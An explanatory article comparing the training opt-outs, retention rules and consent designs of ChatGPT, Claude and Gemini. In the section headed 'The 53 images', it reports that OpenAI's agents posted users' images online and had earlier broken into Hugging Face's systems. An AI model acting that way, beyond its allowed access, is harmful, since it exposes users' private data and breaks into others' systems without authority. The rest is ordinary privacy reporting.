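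Sottiaux seems to be right about chats, but the two routes haven't always covered the same products. In March 2026, according to OpenAI, a portal request also covered Sora, the company's video generator, while the ChatGPT switch did not. Careful users understandably wondered whether they needed both.

The switch applies across web and mobile for people who sign in. When people use ChatGPT without signing in, the browser stores the choice, so they have to set it again in each new browser or on another computer.

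Turning the switch off protects only new conversations from training, and OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* italicizes the word "new". OpenAI makes no such promise about earlier chats, and its wording doesn't make clear whether a message added to one of them now counts as new. Archiving an old chat doesn't affect whether OpenAI can train on it. Deleting it is more reliable, but that won't prevent training on a copy OpenAI has already unlinked from the account.

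### What the main switch leaves out

A user who has turned off the main switch still has six more places to check, by the count of the technology site Notebookcheck. Several of those concern other uses of a conversation, such as memory and connected apps. For training itself, these are the cases that don't simply follow the switch:

| Material | With the main switch off, can OpenAI still train on it? | Separate control |
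|---|---|---|
| Voice conversations | Depends on the voice control | Yes |
| Codex environments | Depends on the Codex control | Yes, "Include environments" |
| Pages visited in the Atlas browser | No | Yes, "Include web browsing", which needs the main switch on |
| Conversations with a rated answer | Yes, the whole conversation | None, except not rating |
| Trusted Access sessions | Yes | None |

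A separate control for voice makes sense because speech can identify a person even after a filter has removed every name from the transcript, so some people might share text but not sound. The voice option that OpenAI added to its mobile apps in April 2024 was off by default, according to TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT rolls out data controls v2 with enhanced privacy options*. OpenAI's current help pages mention the control but not its default.

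The main switch covers Codex tasks. A separate setting, "Include environments", controls additional context from the workspace where the agent carries them out. Neither the main switch nor a portal request changes this setting, and OpenAI's two main help pages on training don't give its default. Programmers have particular reason to check it, since the code in a workspace may belong to an employer or client who never agreed to its use for training.

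Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with ChatGPT built in. Its separate training setting protects users more than the main switch does. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the company trains on the pages people browse only if they turn on "Include web browsing", which is off by default and unavailable when the main switch is off. Even with this setting on, OpenAI leaves out pages whose owners have blocked its web crawler.

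The exception is a page that the user attaches to a chat through the browser's sidebar. It counts as part of the chat, so the main switch controls whether it can be used for training. For example, somebody might open a letter from their insurer in Atlas and attach the page to ask the sidebar what it means. If the main switch is on, as it is by default, the letter becomes eligible for training even though "Include web browsing" is off.

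Rating an answer is the exception to the opt-out that people are most likely to trigger by accident. Someone who gives a thumbs down means to comment on one answer, and may not realise that they are also releasing what they wrote an hour earlier on another subject for training. OpenAI fairly describes the rating as a choice to give feedback, but only people who have read the rule are also choosing to release the conversation. OpenAI's policy page of March 2026 explained how to opt out without mentioning ratings.

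OpenAI's Trusted Access programs, which include Daybreak Blue, support more sensitive work. During Daybreak sessions on a personal account, OpenAI may train on the content even if the main training switch is off. OpenAI says the data helps it strengthen safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, which is plausible because ordinary chats contain few good examples. But Daybreak users are probably security specialists, and their sessions may describe weaknesses in real systems. Anyone can avoid rating answers and still use ChatGPT normally, but a Daybreak user who objects to training has to work elsewhere, or at least outside a personal account.

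### Temporary chats and personalised ads

OpenAI does not use temporary chats for training, whatever the main switch is set to. If the user saves a temporary chat, OpenAI treats it as a regular chat under the account's ordinary settings, so it becomes eligible for training if the user has left the main switch at its default.

OpenAI's rules don't make clear whether it can train on a temporary chat after the user rates an answer. Under one rule, the company doesn't train on temporary chats, but under another, a rating lets it train on the whole conversation. A cautious user would avoid rating answers in temporary chats.

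Temporary chats are also free of ads, which OpenAI began testing with adults in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes two switches, one for personalising ads and one for letting past chats and memory influence them. Users can also delete their ads data, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not users' chats.

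Accounts of the default for personalised ads differ. Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), a blog post from the first days of the American test, describes personalisation as on until the user turns it off. A screenshot on OpenAI's help page also shows both switches on. But Help Net Security reported an opt-in prompt in August, though its article doesn't name a country. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI changed its approach as it expanded, or asks first only in some places. OpenAI didn't initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

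OpenAI doesn't place ads near chats about health, mental health or politics, so someone asking about a rash shouldn't see one under the answer. The help page doesn't cover whether that chat can affect the ads they see in later chats if personalisation is on.

People on the Free plan can also refuse ads altogether, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation and deep research. As with the 2023 switch, refusing one use of the data means giving up something useful. OpenAI has a better argument this time, because ads help pay for the free service, whereas a list of old chats costs the same to store whether or not the company trains on them. But the effect on the user's choice is similar, since a person who keeps the ads may dislike them but need the messages.

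### The order to keep deleted chats

For about four and a half months in 2025, the exception for legal reasons overrode OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days, affecting nearly all individual users.

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its chat logs as evidence. The court wanted to know whether the chats that users deleted contained a disproportionate share of that evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, directed OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs that users had asked it to delete and logs that "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it to delete. Her wording also covers temporary chats, which OpenAI normally deletes.

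OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also rejected the company's objection. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he said it was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus and Pro plans, the Team plan for businesses, and most API customers. It didn't cover Enterprise or Edu customers. It also couldn't affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores what they send. Individual users have no equivalent. Their closest option is a temporary chat, but OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days, and a court could order the company to preserve it during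 that time.

The order did not affect the training switch. OpenAI said the order didn't change whose chats it trained on, and that it kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. Users lost control over retention, which the training switch doesn't govern.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the two sides agreed in October, ended the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep preserving the output of accounts that the parties had agreed on. An American who deleted a chat in July 2025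 therefore could not count on it being gone by Christmas. OpenAI dates the stored data from April 2025, a month before the order, presumably because chats deleted in the previous 30 days were still on its systems.

The publishers also obtained chats that nobody had deleted. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million consumer logs from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. The court upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The 20 million exclude temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Its list of exclusions doesn't mention chats whose owners had refused training, so deleting a chat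 in 2023 gave better protection from disclosure in this lawsuit than turning off the training switch.

### Reports of a switch that turned itself back on

On 9 and 10 September 2026, users of the technology forum Hacker News reported that they had turned off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting and later found it on again. One had written down when they turned it off, according to The AI Downside. Another had turned it off the previous week, and another found it back on after resubscribing and updating the app. Other users, especially in the European Union, replied that theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee wrote in the thread that the company takes great care with people's privacy, but didn't explain the reports.

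A forum thread can't show how common the problem is. People whose switch stayed off have little reason to post, and some who did post may have misremembered or changed the setting in a different account.

OpenAI's rules also allow some innocent explanations. When somebody uses ChatGPT signed out, the browser stores the choice, so clearing the browser's data would probably restore the default. And because the portal and the switch are independent, somebody who opted out through the portal might still see the switch on. Neither explains why a subscriber who turned off the switch itself would find it on after renewing. A bug that loses the setting when a plan changes could explain that, and so could a deliberate reset, but The AI Downside found no evidence of intent, and OpenAI maintains that it respects opt-outs. This wouldn't be hard to test by opting out on a batch of accounts, updating the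 app on some, letting the subscription lapse on others, and checking which switches changed.

If even a few of the reports are accurate, the affected users can't fully undo the damage. Conversations they had while the switch was on became eligible for training, and turning it off again protects only new ones. They may not notice for a long time, because the chat window looks the same whether the switch is on or off.

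### The 53 images

Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, traces the images to accounts that let OpenAI train on their data, and Mills reports that the users had not opted out.

The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) describes the same people as users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The facts don't support that, because the setting is opt-out and users who had not opted out include everyone who never opened the settings menu. OpenAI says it can't link the images back to accounts, so presumably it can't find out how many of these users had made a decision.

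Before training, OpenAI unlinks data from accounts and filters out names, but this does little to anonymize a photograph of someone's face. According to Constantin, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that data treated this way may still contain personal details. Unlinking would also make it hard for OpenAI to warn people if their pictures leaked, because it wouldn't know whose they were.

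OpenAI called the posting "not an appropriate use of this data". The leaks happened before it added safeguards in response to an earlier incident, in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. By late September, OpenAI had got most of the images taken down and was working on the rest. It would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. The Brussels Times adds that the figure of 53 might refer to images or to users, who could each have uploaded several images.

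If these users had turned the switch off before uploading, the images would have stayed out of the training data, unless an exception applied, such as a rated answer in the same chat. Turning it off afterwards would not have removed them. The count of 53 is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it includes only what OpenAI had found by 25 September, and the company expected its investigation to take months.

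## Claude: the 2025 change from opt-in to opt-out

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic originally did not train Claude on consumer chats unless users agreed. In 2025 it asked everyone with a personal account to choose again, on a screen where permission to train was already selected.

### The rule before the change

Anthropic promised in the 1 May British version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) not to train on users' material unless it was already public, with two exceptions. Anthropic could use a conversation if the user rated an answer or gave other feedback. It could also use chats that its safety systems had flagged, for example to train models for its trust and safety team, which looks for misuse.

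People usually call the earlier policy opt-in, but it isn't clear whether users had a setting to turn on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a note for the monitoring project Open Terms Archive, describes a setting that users could enable. *One Tech Tip*, an ABC News guide written before the change, says users gave permission for one response at a time, with a thumbs up, a thumbs down or an email to the company. Either way, users who did nothing contributed no chats to training, except any that a safety system flagged.

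### The notice of August 2025

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. The change covered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when used through those plans, but not business, government and education accounts or the API. Existing users at first had until 28 September to decide, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Anthropic's change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), shows that the deadline moved to 8 October but includes no reason.

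Anthropic emailed users about the change and showed them a pop-up titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies". A screenshot in The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) shows a large black "Accept" button. A much smaller switch, labelled "You can help improve Claude", was already on. A faint "Not now" button let people postpone the decision. After the deadline, users had to choose a setting before they could continue using Claude.

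The Accept button applied to the new terms, and the switch controlled whether Anthropic could train on the user's chats. To refuse training, a user had to turn off the switch and then press Accept, according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*. A user who meant to refuse might well avoid "Accept" and press "Not now", which did not opt them out. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025), a summary from India's institute of chartered accountants, describes Accept as the button that opts the user in, which was true only if the switch stayed on.

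According to The Decoder, anyone who had not opted out by the deadline would be allowing training. Anthropic's own description differs slightly. People who had ignored the pop-up had to choose before they could continue, and people who never came back contributed nothing, because the change applied only to new or resumed chats. So nobody entered the training pool without pressing a button, though people could press it without noticing the training switch.

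### A forced choice with a default inside it

The deadline made this a forced choice, and the position of the switch gave the choice a default. Each could affect people differently.

Few employees joined the American savings plan when they had to sign up themselves, probably mainly because they put it off. In the weeks before Anthropic's deadline, delaying protected users' privacy, because those who kept pressing "Not now" stayed under the old policy. After the deadline they could no longer postpone the choice, so procrastination can't explain why anyone ended up with training on.

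Effort can still explain some of the default's effect. Turning off the switch took one click, but users first had to notice it and work out what it did, and they saw the pop-up when they had opened Claude to do something else. Even the effort of one click can be enough to keep people on a default, as in the organ donation experiment.

The label could also work as an endorsement, because it presents training as a way to help. People who trusted Anthropic would be the most likely to take that as advice. heise online's *Opt-out required* (2025) notes that the company had set itself apart from competitors by not training on chats. Its users may therefore have been unusually trusting. But the policy may also have attracted people who cared unusually about privacy, and they would have looked for the switch.

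It is harder to tell which choice the endowment effect favoured. Existing users already had Anthropic's promise not to train on their chats by default, so reluctance to give something up should have favoured refusing. On the screen, however, "on" looked like the existing setting, and merely labelling an option the status quo has been enough to make people like it more.

New users saw the setting while signing up. Anthropic describes this as selecting a preference, ICAI's summary calls it an active choice, and MacRumors describes it as a chance to opt out. The terms allow training "unless you opt out of training through your account settings", so leaving the setting alone permits it. New users have no earlier promise to lose, are already clicking through a series of screens, and must decide before they have written anything. Existing users who paused at the pop-up could at least consider their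 past chats, such as one about a divorce.

### Five years or 30 days

The same switch changes how long Anthropic keeps conversations. If training is on, it may keep new and resumed chats in its training systems for up to five years, in a form separated from the user's identity. If training is off, its existing 30-day rule applies. Under that rule, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. The page sets no expiry date for chats that people leave in their history.

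For people who miss the change, the default lets Anthropic keep undeleted chats for much longer. They can still delete a chat, and Anthropic promises not to train future models on deleted chats, so University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) goes too far when it warns that the 30-day deletion window "vanishes" for them.

Anthropic justified the five-year retention period by the length of model development. Models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, heise online reports, and the company argued that consistent data over longer periods makes a model's behaviour more stable. This reasoning supports keeping chats for two years well, but five years less well, unless Anthropic expects to reuse the same chats across several generations of models.

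Tying retention to training has a different effect here from OpenAI's 2023 switch, which took away chat history from people who refused. At Anthropic, refusing costs no features and brings shorter retention. If $t$ is again how much a user minds training, $c$ the effort of switching it off, and $r$ how much they dislike the longer retention, they refuse when

$$t + r > c$$

Tying data retention to the training setting should produce more refusals than a switch for training alone, at least among people who know about the tie. Someone who is happy to contribute to training but wants the stored copy gone after a year would have to delete their chats by hand.

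### What a refusal leaves in place

| Chat in a personal account | Can Anthropic train on it? | How long it may keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Training switch on | Yes | Up to 5 years |
| Training switch off | No | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Flagged by safety systems, switch off | Yes, for safety purposes | Up to 2 years, and the safety scores up to 7 |
| Answer rated by the user, switch off | Yes, the whole conversation | 5 years |

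Anthropic widened the exception for flagged chats when it changed the default. The May terms mentioned detecting violations and enforcing the rules, and the autumn terms added advancing the company's safety research. The addition could cover much of Anthropic's work, since it calls itself a safety and research company. Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), dated March, still has the narrower wording, which refers to training models for the safeguards team.

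Users can't tell which chats fall outside the opt-out, because that depends on what an automated system flags. Such systems make mistakes, and a novelist writing a convincing swindler might be flagged without breaking any rule. The system looks for violations of the usage policy, so each revision of that policy can also change which chats are flagged. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the latest revision, which took effect on 12 November. The revision gathers the rules against fake accounts and influence campaigns into one section and also addresses abusive behaviour toward the company's models. Anthropic presents most of the changes as clarifications. Anthropic separates flagged chats from the user's account but can reconnect them to enforce its rules, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026).

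The exception for ratings works much as it does at OpenAI. Anthropic removes the user's identity from the conversation first and doesn't combine it with the user's other chats.

Even with training on, Anthropic does not use incognito chats, its version of temporary chats, to improve Claude. It also excludes raw content from connected apps, unless somebody copies it into the conversation. It does use data collected by Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the browser. OpenAI is more cautious with browsing data, which has a separate setting in Atlas that is off by default.

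### Changing the answer later

Users can turn the switch off at any time. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company then stops using new chats for training and leaves previously stored chats out of future training runs. The data remains in runs that have already started and in finished models.

When a user turns the training setting off, Anthropic promises to stop using their stored chats in new training runs, while OpenAI promises only to leave out new conversations. Someone who pressed Accept too quickly in September 2025 and noticed in December could still keep the autumn's chats out of any training run that had not yet begun. Anthropic does not promise to erase the stored chats when the setting is turned off, so deleting them as well is safer.

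Users can also make old conversations available for training without meaning to. The change covers resumed chats, and the March help page lists "the entire related conversation" among the data Anthropic may use. If somebody with the switch on adds one question to a chat from 2024, Anthropic can presumably train on the whole chat, including what they wrote when the terms ruled out training. Starting a new chat avoids this.

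### Why Anthropic wanted the chats

Anthropic gave two main reasons in its announcement. Chats would help future models get better at skills such as coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It also told heise online that real interactions show which answers people find useful, which matters especially in programming. For example, if a programmer runs the suggested code and comes back with an error message, that suggests the answer was wrong.

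The argument about skills is plausible. The one about safety needs more care, because Anthropic could already train its safety models on flagged chats. The new default added unflagged chats, including scams that the systems missed and many ordinary conversations that show what harmless use looks like. Both would help. But scammers have more reason than other users to opt out, so the chats Anthropic would most like to catch are probably underrepresented among the new ones.

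### The case for training unless people object

Companies that train by default can make a broader argument than Anthropic's, based partly on volume. If one chat in 100,000 contains a rare kind of mistake or misuse, a million volunteered chats would contain about ten examples, while a hundred million would contain about a thousand, enough to learn something from.

The other part is that volunteers are unusual. Let $p$ be the share of users whose chats are in the pool, and compare the average of some quantity among those in the pool, $y_{\text{in}}$, with the average among those outside it, $y_{\text{out}}$. The pool differs from the whole body of users by

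$$\text{bias} = (1 - p)\,(y_{\text{in}} - y_{\text{out}})$$

As an invented example, suppose that under opt-in one user in ten volunteers, and half of the volunteers' chats are about programming, compared with a fifth of everyone else's. The pool then overstates the share of chats about programming by $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ percentage points. If one user in five refuses under opt-out and the two groups still differ by 30 points, the pool is off by only $0.2 \times 30 = 6$ points. A model trained on the volunteers' chats would serve programmers well but might be worse for somebody asking about a tenancy agreement. Collecting more chats from the same volunteers wouldn't help, because the error depends only on the share of users left out and how much their chats differ from the volunteers'.

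A company can correct part of this bias without changing the default by measuring how people use its assistant and giving more weight to volunteers' chats on underrepresented topics. It can't correct for differences it doesn't know about, such as how people who never volunteer phrase their questions. The opt-out pool also has a gap, since the people who refuse probably include many with the most sensitive things to discuss.

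Opt-out can also be defended as fair, because everyone benefits when the assistant improves, including people who contribute nothing, and any one chat carries a low risk. If people can refuse without losing anything, a company may reasonably assume that most of those who don't refuse don't mind.

That last step is the weak one. In the savings plan, automatic enrolment raised participation most among the groups least likely to join on their own. A training default probably does the same, which is why it gives a more representative pool. But these people's agreement is also the least certain, because they would not have signed up without the default. A default that collects data more effectively therefore makes enrolment weaker evidence of consent.

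A company can build a competitive assistant without training on chats by default, as Anthropic did for years. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists the company's other sources, which include the public internet, data licensed from businesses, and material from paid workers. The opt-in rule was therefore workable, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic could have kept up without consumer chats, particularly in coding, where competitors already had them.

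### The objection about consent

The Decoder called the pop-up a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. It pointed to the contrast between the large button and the small switch, the faint "Not now", and the hard-to-find instructions for changing the setting later. It also argued that the design breaks European law, under which a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent.

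The criticism of the design seems right. Two buttons of equal size, one to allow training and one to refuse it, would have taken no more room and would have forced the same choice without a default. The legal argument depends on whether Anthropic relies on consent. Wheeler quotes the revised policy, which gives a different legal ground, the company's "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society. For that ground, European law requires a balancing test and a right to object instead of freely given consent.

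Anthropic's announcement and help pages present the change as something users permit, with phrases such as "if you choose to allow us", but the terms describe an opt-out. If the legal basis doesn't require users to agree, it is misleading to tell them that they have.

Other criticism was less fair. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, a page from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, calls the switch to opt-out a "quiet change". Anthropic published an announcement, emailed its users and showed each of them a screen that they eventually had to answer. ChatGPT's users got less notice when they signed up under OpenAI's default. The page's main advice is sound, though. Jennifer King, who led the Stanford comparison of privacy policies, recommends opting out wherever possible, and Anthropic's users lose nothing by doing so.

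People who chose Claude because of the old promise have a complaint that is harder to answer. They could keep the old terms only if they noticed a small switch, even though Anthropic was the one that had changed its mind. Anthropic could have left existing users opted out and applied the new default only to people who signed up later. It presumably didn't because it would have lost a large part of the data, at least at first.

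### The terms in late 2026

Anthropic has revised its privacy policy several times since, without changing the default. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, compares two of the versions. Unless the user opted out, in January 2026 Anthropic could use chats to "train our models and improve our Services", and from July it could use them to "train and improve Anthropic AI models". The exceptions for flagged chats and feedback stayed almost word for word the same. ConductAtlas' automated summary, *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, reports that the July version expanded these exceptions, but its own comparison contradicts this.

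The July revision mostly concerned identity checks, connected apps and Claude's multi-step tasks. It also added a category for people who take part in Anthropic's studies and interviews, and PPC Land reports that the purposes listed for their data include training models. A version dated 10 September mainly changed the disclosures for South Korea. The consumer terms were still dated 8 October 2025 when ConductAtlas listed them alongside the November 2026 usage policy.

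Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. In June, Anthropic (2026) introduced a retention rule for these customers when they use its most capable models, the Mythos class. Consumer plans were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their chats. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that by 23 November Anthropic had softened the rule so that enterprise customers could hold the prompts and responses on their own servers. Individual users do not have this option.

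### How many people refused

Anthropic gives no figure for opt-outs in its announcement, change log or help pages on training. It must know the number, since every existing user who kept using Claude had to choose whether to allow training.

If 20 percent of users had turned the switch off, that figure alone would not show how many of the other 80 percent were glad to contribute and how many pressed the black button without reading. Finding out would take a comparison like the one in the organ donation experiment, and the sign-up screen would be a good place for it. Anthropic could randomly show each new user one of three versions, with the switch on, with it off, or with two equal buttons and neither selected.

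## Gemini: one switch for saved history and training

A single Gemini setting determined whether Google saved a user's chats and whether it could train on them, so anyone who refused training also lost their chat history. OpenAI and Anthropic now let people make these two choices separately. On 16 November 2026 Google announced that it would split the setting in two, with the change reaching users over the following weeks.

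### On for adults, off for teenagers

Google first called the setting Gemini Apps Activity and renamed it Keep Activity in September 2025. According to the October version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), while the setting is on, Google saves chats and uploads to the user's account and uses them to improve its services, including to train AI models. If the user turns it off, new chats don't appear in the history, and Google doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. Turning it off affects only future chats, so a user who doesn't want Google to keep or use older ones has to delete them as well.

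In its August 2024 notice, Google stated that the setting was on by default for users aged 18 or older and that younger users could choose to turn it on. Google could easily measure the effect of this default by comparing users just under and just over 18, who probably feel much the same about training. If far more of the older group had the setting on, the default would explain most of the difference. Google gives no such figures in its notices.

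Paying for Gemini doesn't change the default. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that Google's help pages made no distinction between free and paid plans when checked on 8 November.

In work accounts, an administrator controls the history setting for everyone, and Google (2025) described the default as on, with chats kept for 18 months. The privacy protections in the organisation's contract apply whether history is on or off. Google therefore had no technical reason to make people with personal accounts choose between saved chats and similar protections.

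Keep Activity also covers some material from outside Gemini. Since March 2026, users have been able to import chats from other assistants, and Google treats these like any other chats, including for training. Someone who had opted out of training at OpenAI could make years of ChatGPT conversations available to Google for training by importing them with Keep Activity on, as it is by default. When Gemini operates Android apps, it takes screenshots of what they display. Reviewers look at these, and Google uses them to improve its services if Keep Activity is on.

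### One chat, three retention periods

Suppose the person with the rash is an adult who asks Gemini about it on 1 March 2026 and uploads the photograph.

If they have never changed the settings, Google automatically deletes the chat after 18 months, around 1 September 2027. They can shorten the period to three months, lengthen it to 36, or turn off automatic deletion. If they had turned off Keep Activity beforehand, Google would have kept the chat with their account for 72 hours, until 4 March. During that time it could have used the last 24 hours of chats as context for its answers.

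Now suppose that Keep Activity is on and a human reviewer reads the chat on 10 March. The user regrets sharing the photograph and deletes the chat on 15 March. This removes the chat from their account, but Google may keep the reviewed copy for up to three years, along with related data such as language, device type and location. If the three years run from the review, which Google doesn't specify, the copy could last until March 2029, a year and a half longer than the chat would have stayed in the history if the user hadn't deleted it. The user can't find or request this copy through their history, because Google has disconnected it from the account. Deleting the chat on 5 March, before anyone had selected it for review, would presumably have prevented Google from keeping this copy.

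Google doesn't state what share of chats its reviewers read. In 2024 it called them a random sample, and it now calls them a subset. Even a small share adds up for a regular user, though. If reviewers read a share $q$ of all chats, picked at random, the chance that they read at least one of a person's $n$ chats is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

As an invented example, suppose reviewers read one chat in a thousand. Someone who has five chats a day has 1,825 in a year, and there is an 84 percent chance that a reviewer reads at least one of them. So the three-year rule could easily apply to most heavy users, though only to a few of their chats.

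Google now promises less about how it protects people during human review than it did in early 2024, though its practices may not have changed. In its privacy notice and help pages from that time, Google promised to disconnect conversations from users' accounts before reviewers saw them, and described automated tools that helped remove details such as email addresses and phone numbers. In the 2026 text, Google promises to disconnect chats before sending them to "service providers", meaning outside contractors, and the section on human review doesn't mention the tools.

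### What stays outside the switch

Three uses of chats continue after a user turns Keep Activity off.

The first is safety. Google still uses these chats to protect itself, its users and the public, and people may read them for that purpose. Google says it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years and mentions no exception for people who have turned the setting off, so the 72-hour limit probably applies only to chats that nobody reviews.

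The second exception is feedback. Someone who sends Google feedback with Keep Activity off also shares the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and anything Gemini fetched from connected apps. This is broader than the exceptions at OpenAI and Anthropic, where rating an answer shares the conversation it belongs to. A Gemini user who complains about a recipe in the evening may also share a chat about a rash from that morning. Specially trained teams review the feedback, and Google can keep it and the chats for up to three years.

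Finally, Google states that Gemini's settings don't control the processing of chats "to create anonymised data to improve Google services". The notice doesn't define "anonymised", which could cover anything from a harmless count of how many people asked about skin complaints to a chat with only the names removed, which might not be harmless. It is also unclear whether Google can train on this data. Google promises not to train on chats when the setting is off, but elsewhere in the notice "improving services" includes improving AI models. It seems more likely to me that Google produces only statistics, but the wording also allows broader uses.

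Turning off Keep Activity doesn't affect a user's Search history or location timeline, which have their own controls. Gemini on home devices has a separate setting, Home History. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, Google saves Gemini for Home activity for 18 months by default and trains on it while Home History is on.

### Voice recordings have the opposite default

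Google uses people's audio, and the video and screens they share in Gemini Live, its spoken conversation mode, to improve its services only if they turn on a separate setting. AndroidGuys reported in August 2025 that Google had introduced this setting earlier that month, with the default off.

The protection covers audio but not transcripts. Google saves transcripts of Live conversations as ordinary activity, so it can use them for training while Keep Activity is on. The same applies to transcripts of recordings that start by accident, as can happen when Gemini mistakes a noise for "Hey Google".

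Turning on the audio setting lets Google use recordings already stored in the account as well as new ones, but turning it off protects only future recordings. Someone who turns it on for a day may therefore let Google use months of earlier recordings.

In Europe, Google relies on users' consent to improve its services with recordings, but on legitimate interest to do so with written chats. Accordingly, it uses written chats by default but asks users to opt in before it uses recordings, so it is able to run an opt-in for training data.

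### How the meaning of "off" changed

Google has revised its notice often. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) lists 28 new versions between March and October 2026, and classes 17 of them as containing no material change. The larger changes show up when versions from further apart are compared:

| Google's notice | Name of the setting | Human review with it off, apart from feedback | Anonymised data | Voice |
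|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini Apps Activity | None | Not mentioned | Not saved by default |
| March 2025 | Gemini Apps Activity | None | Not mentioned | Google collects Live recordings |
| September 2025 | Keep Activity | For safety | Outside the setting | Saved, with training opt-in |
| October 2026 | Keep Activity | For safety, including temporary chats | Outside the setting | Saved, with training opt-in |

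The retention periods of 18 months, 72 hours and three years stayed the same, but Google weakened its promise to users who turned the setting off. In February 2024 it promised that with the setting off, "future conversations won't be sent for human review". In March 2025 it still described turning the setting off as the way to stop review. By 2 September, it had added the exceptions for safety review and anonymised data. Google may have changed its practice, or it may have begun to describe its existing practice more accurately. Either way, the weaker promise also applied to people who had turned the setting off under the earlier one.

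Google extended the wording again between May and August 2026, adding temporary chats to a sentence that had mentioned safety review only for chats with Keep Activity off.

### The phone and messaging apps, July 2025

Before 7 July 2025, turning off Gemini Apps Activity also stopped Gemini from working with a phone's calling and messaging apps. From that date, Gemini could use Phone, Messages and WhatsApp whether the setting was on or off. Google's email announcing the change alarmed some users, who thought Gemini would access their messages even with the setting off.

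PPC Land described the change as automatic access that users had to turn off by hand. HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection* blamed the unclear email and concluded that people had ended up with more control over their privacy.

HotHardware is right about people who objected to training but wanted to send texts by voice, since they no longer had to accept saved history and training to do so. But some people had probably turned the setting off to keep Gemini away from their messages. The change removed that protection, and they now had to disconnect the apps in a different menu. Although the setting's name never suggested that it controlled access to messages, it had done so, and Google changed the result of a choice these users had already made. An email that plainly said "Gemini can now reach these apps, and here is how to stop it" would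 have served both groups.

### From Gemini Apps Activity to Keep Activity

Google announced the new name in August 2025, in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, and said that when the setting was on, it would use a sample of future uploads, such as files and photos, to improve its services. Google may have been starting to use a permission it already had, because the March notice already listed files, images and screens among the data it used to improve its products.

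The new name, "Keep Activity", refers to saving but not to training. People who want to find last month's chats have an obvious reason to leave the setting on, and would have to read the explanation underneath to learn what else it allows.

Google appears to have kept users' earlier choices. AndroidGuys reported that the setting would stay off for people who had turned the old one off. PPC Land warned that they might find it on again, but the glossary in the same article describes earlier preferences as preserved, so the warning looks like a mistake.

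The same announcement introduced temporary chats, which Google does not use for training and keeps for up to 72 hours. They let users keep one conversation out of training without giving up their whole history. But users have to choose a temporary chat before they start, and they often don't know at the first question that the conversation will turn personal.

### What refusing costs

ChatGPT tied saved history to training for a year, until April 2024. Google kept them tied for more than two years after that, while Gemini gained more features that depended on the setting.

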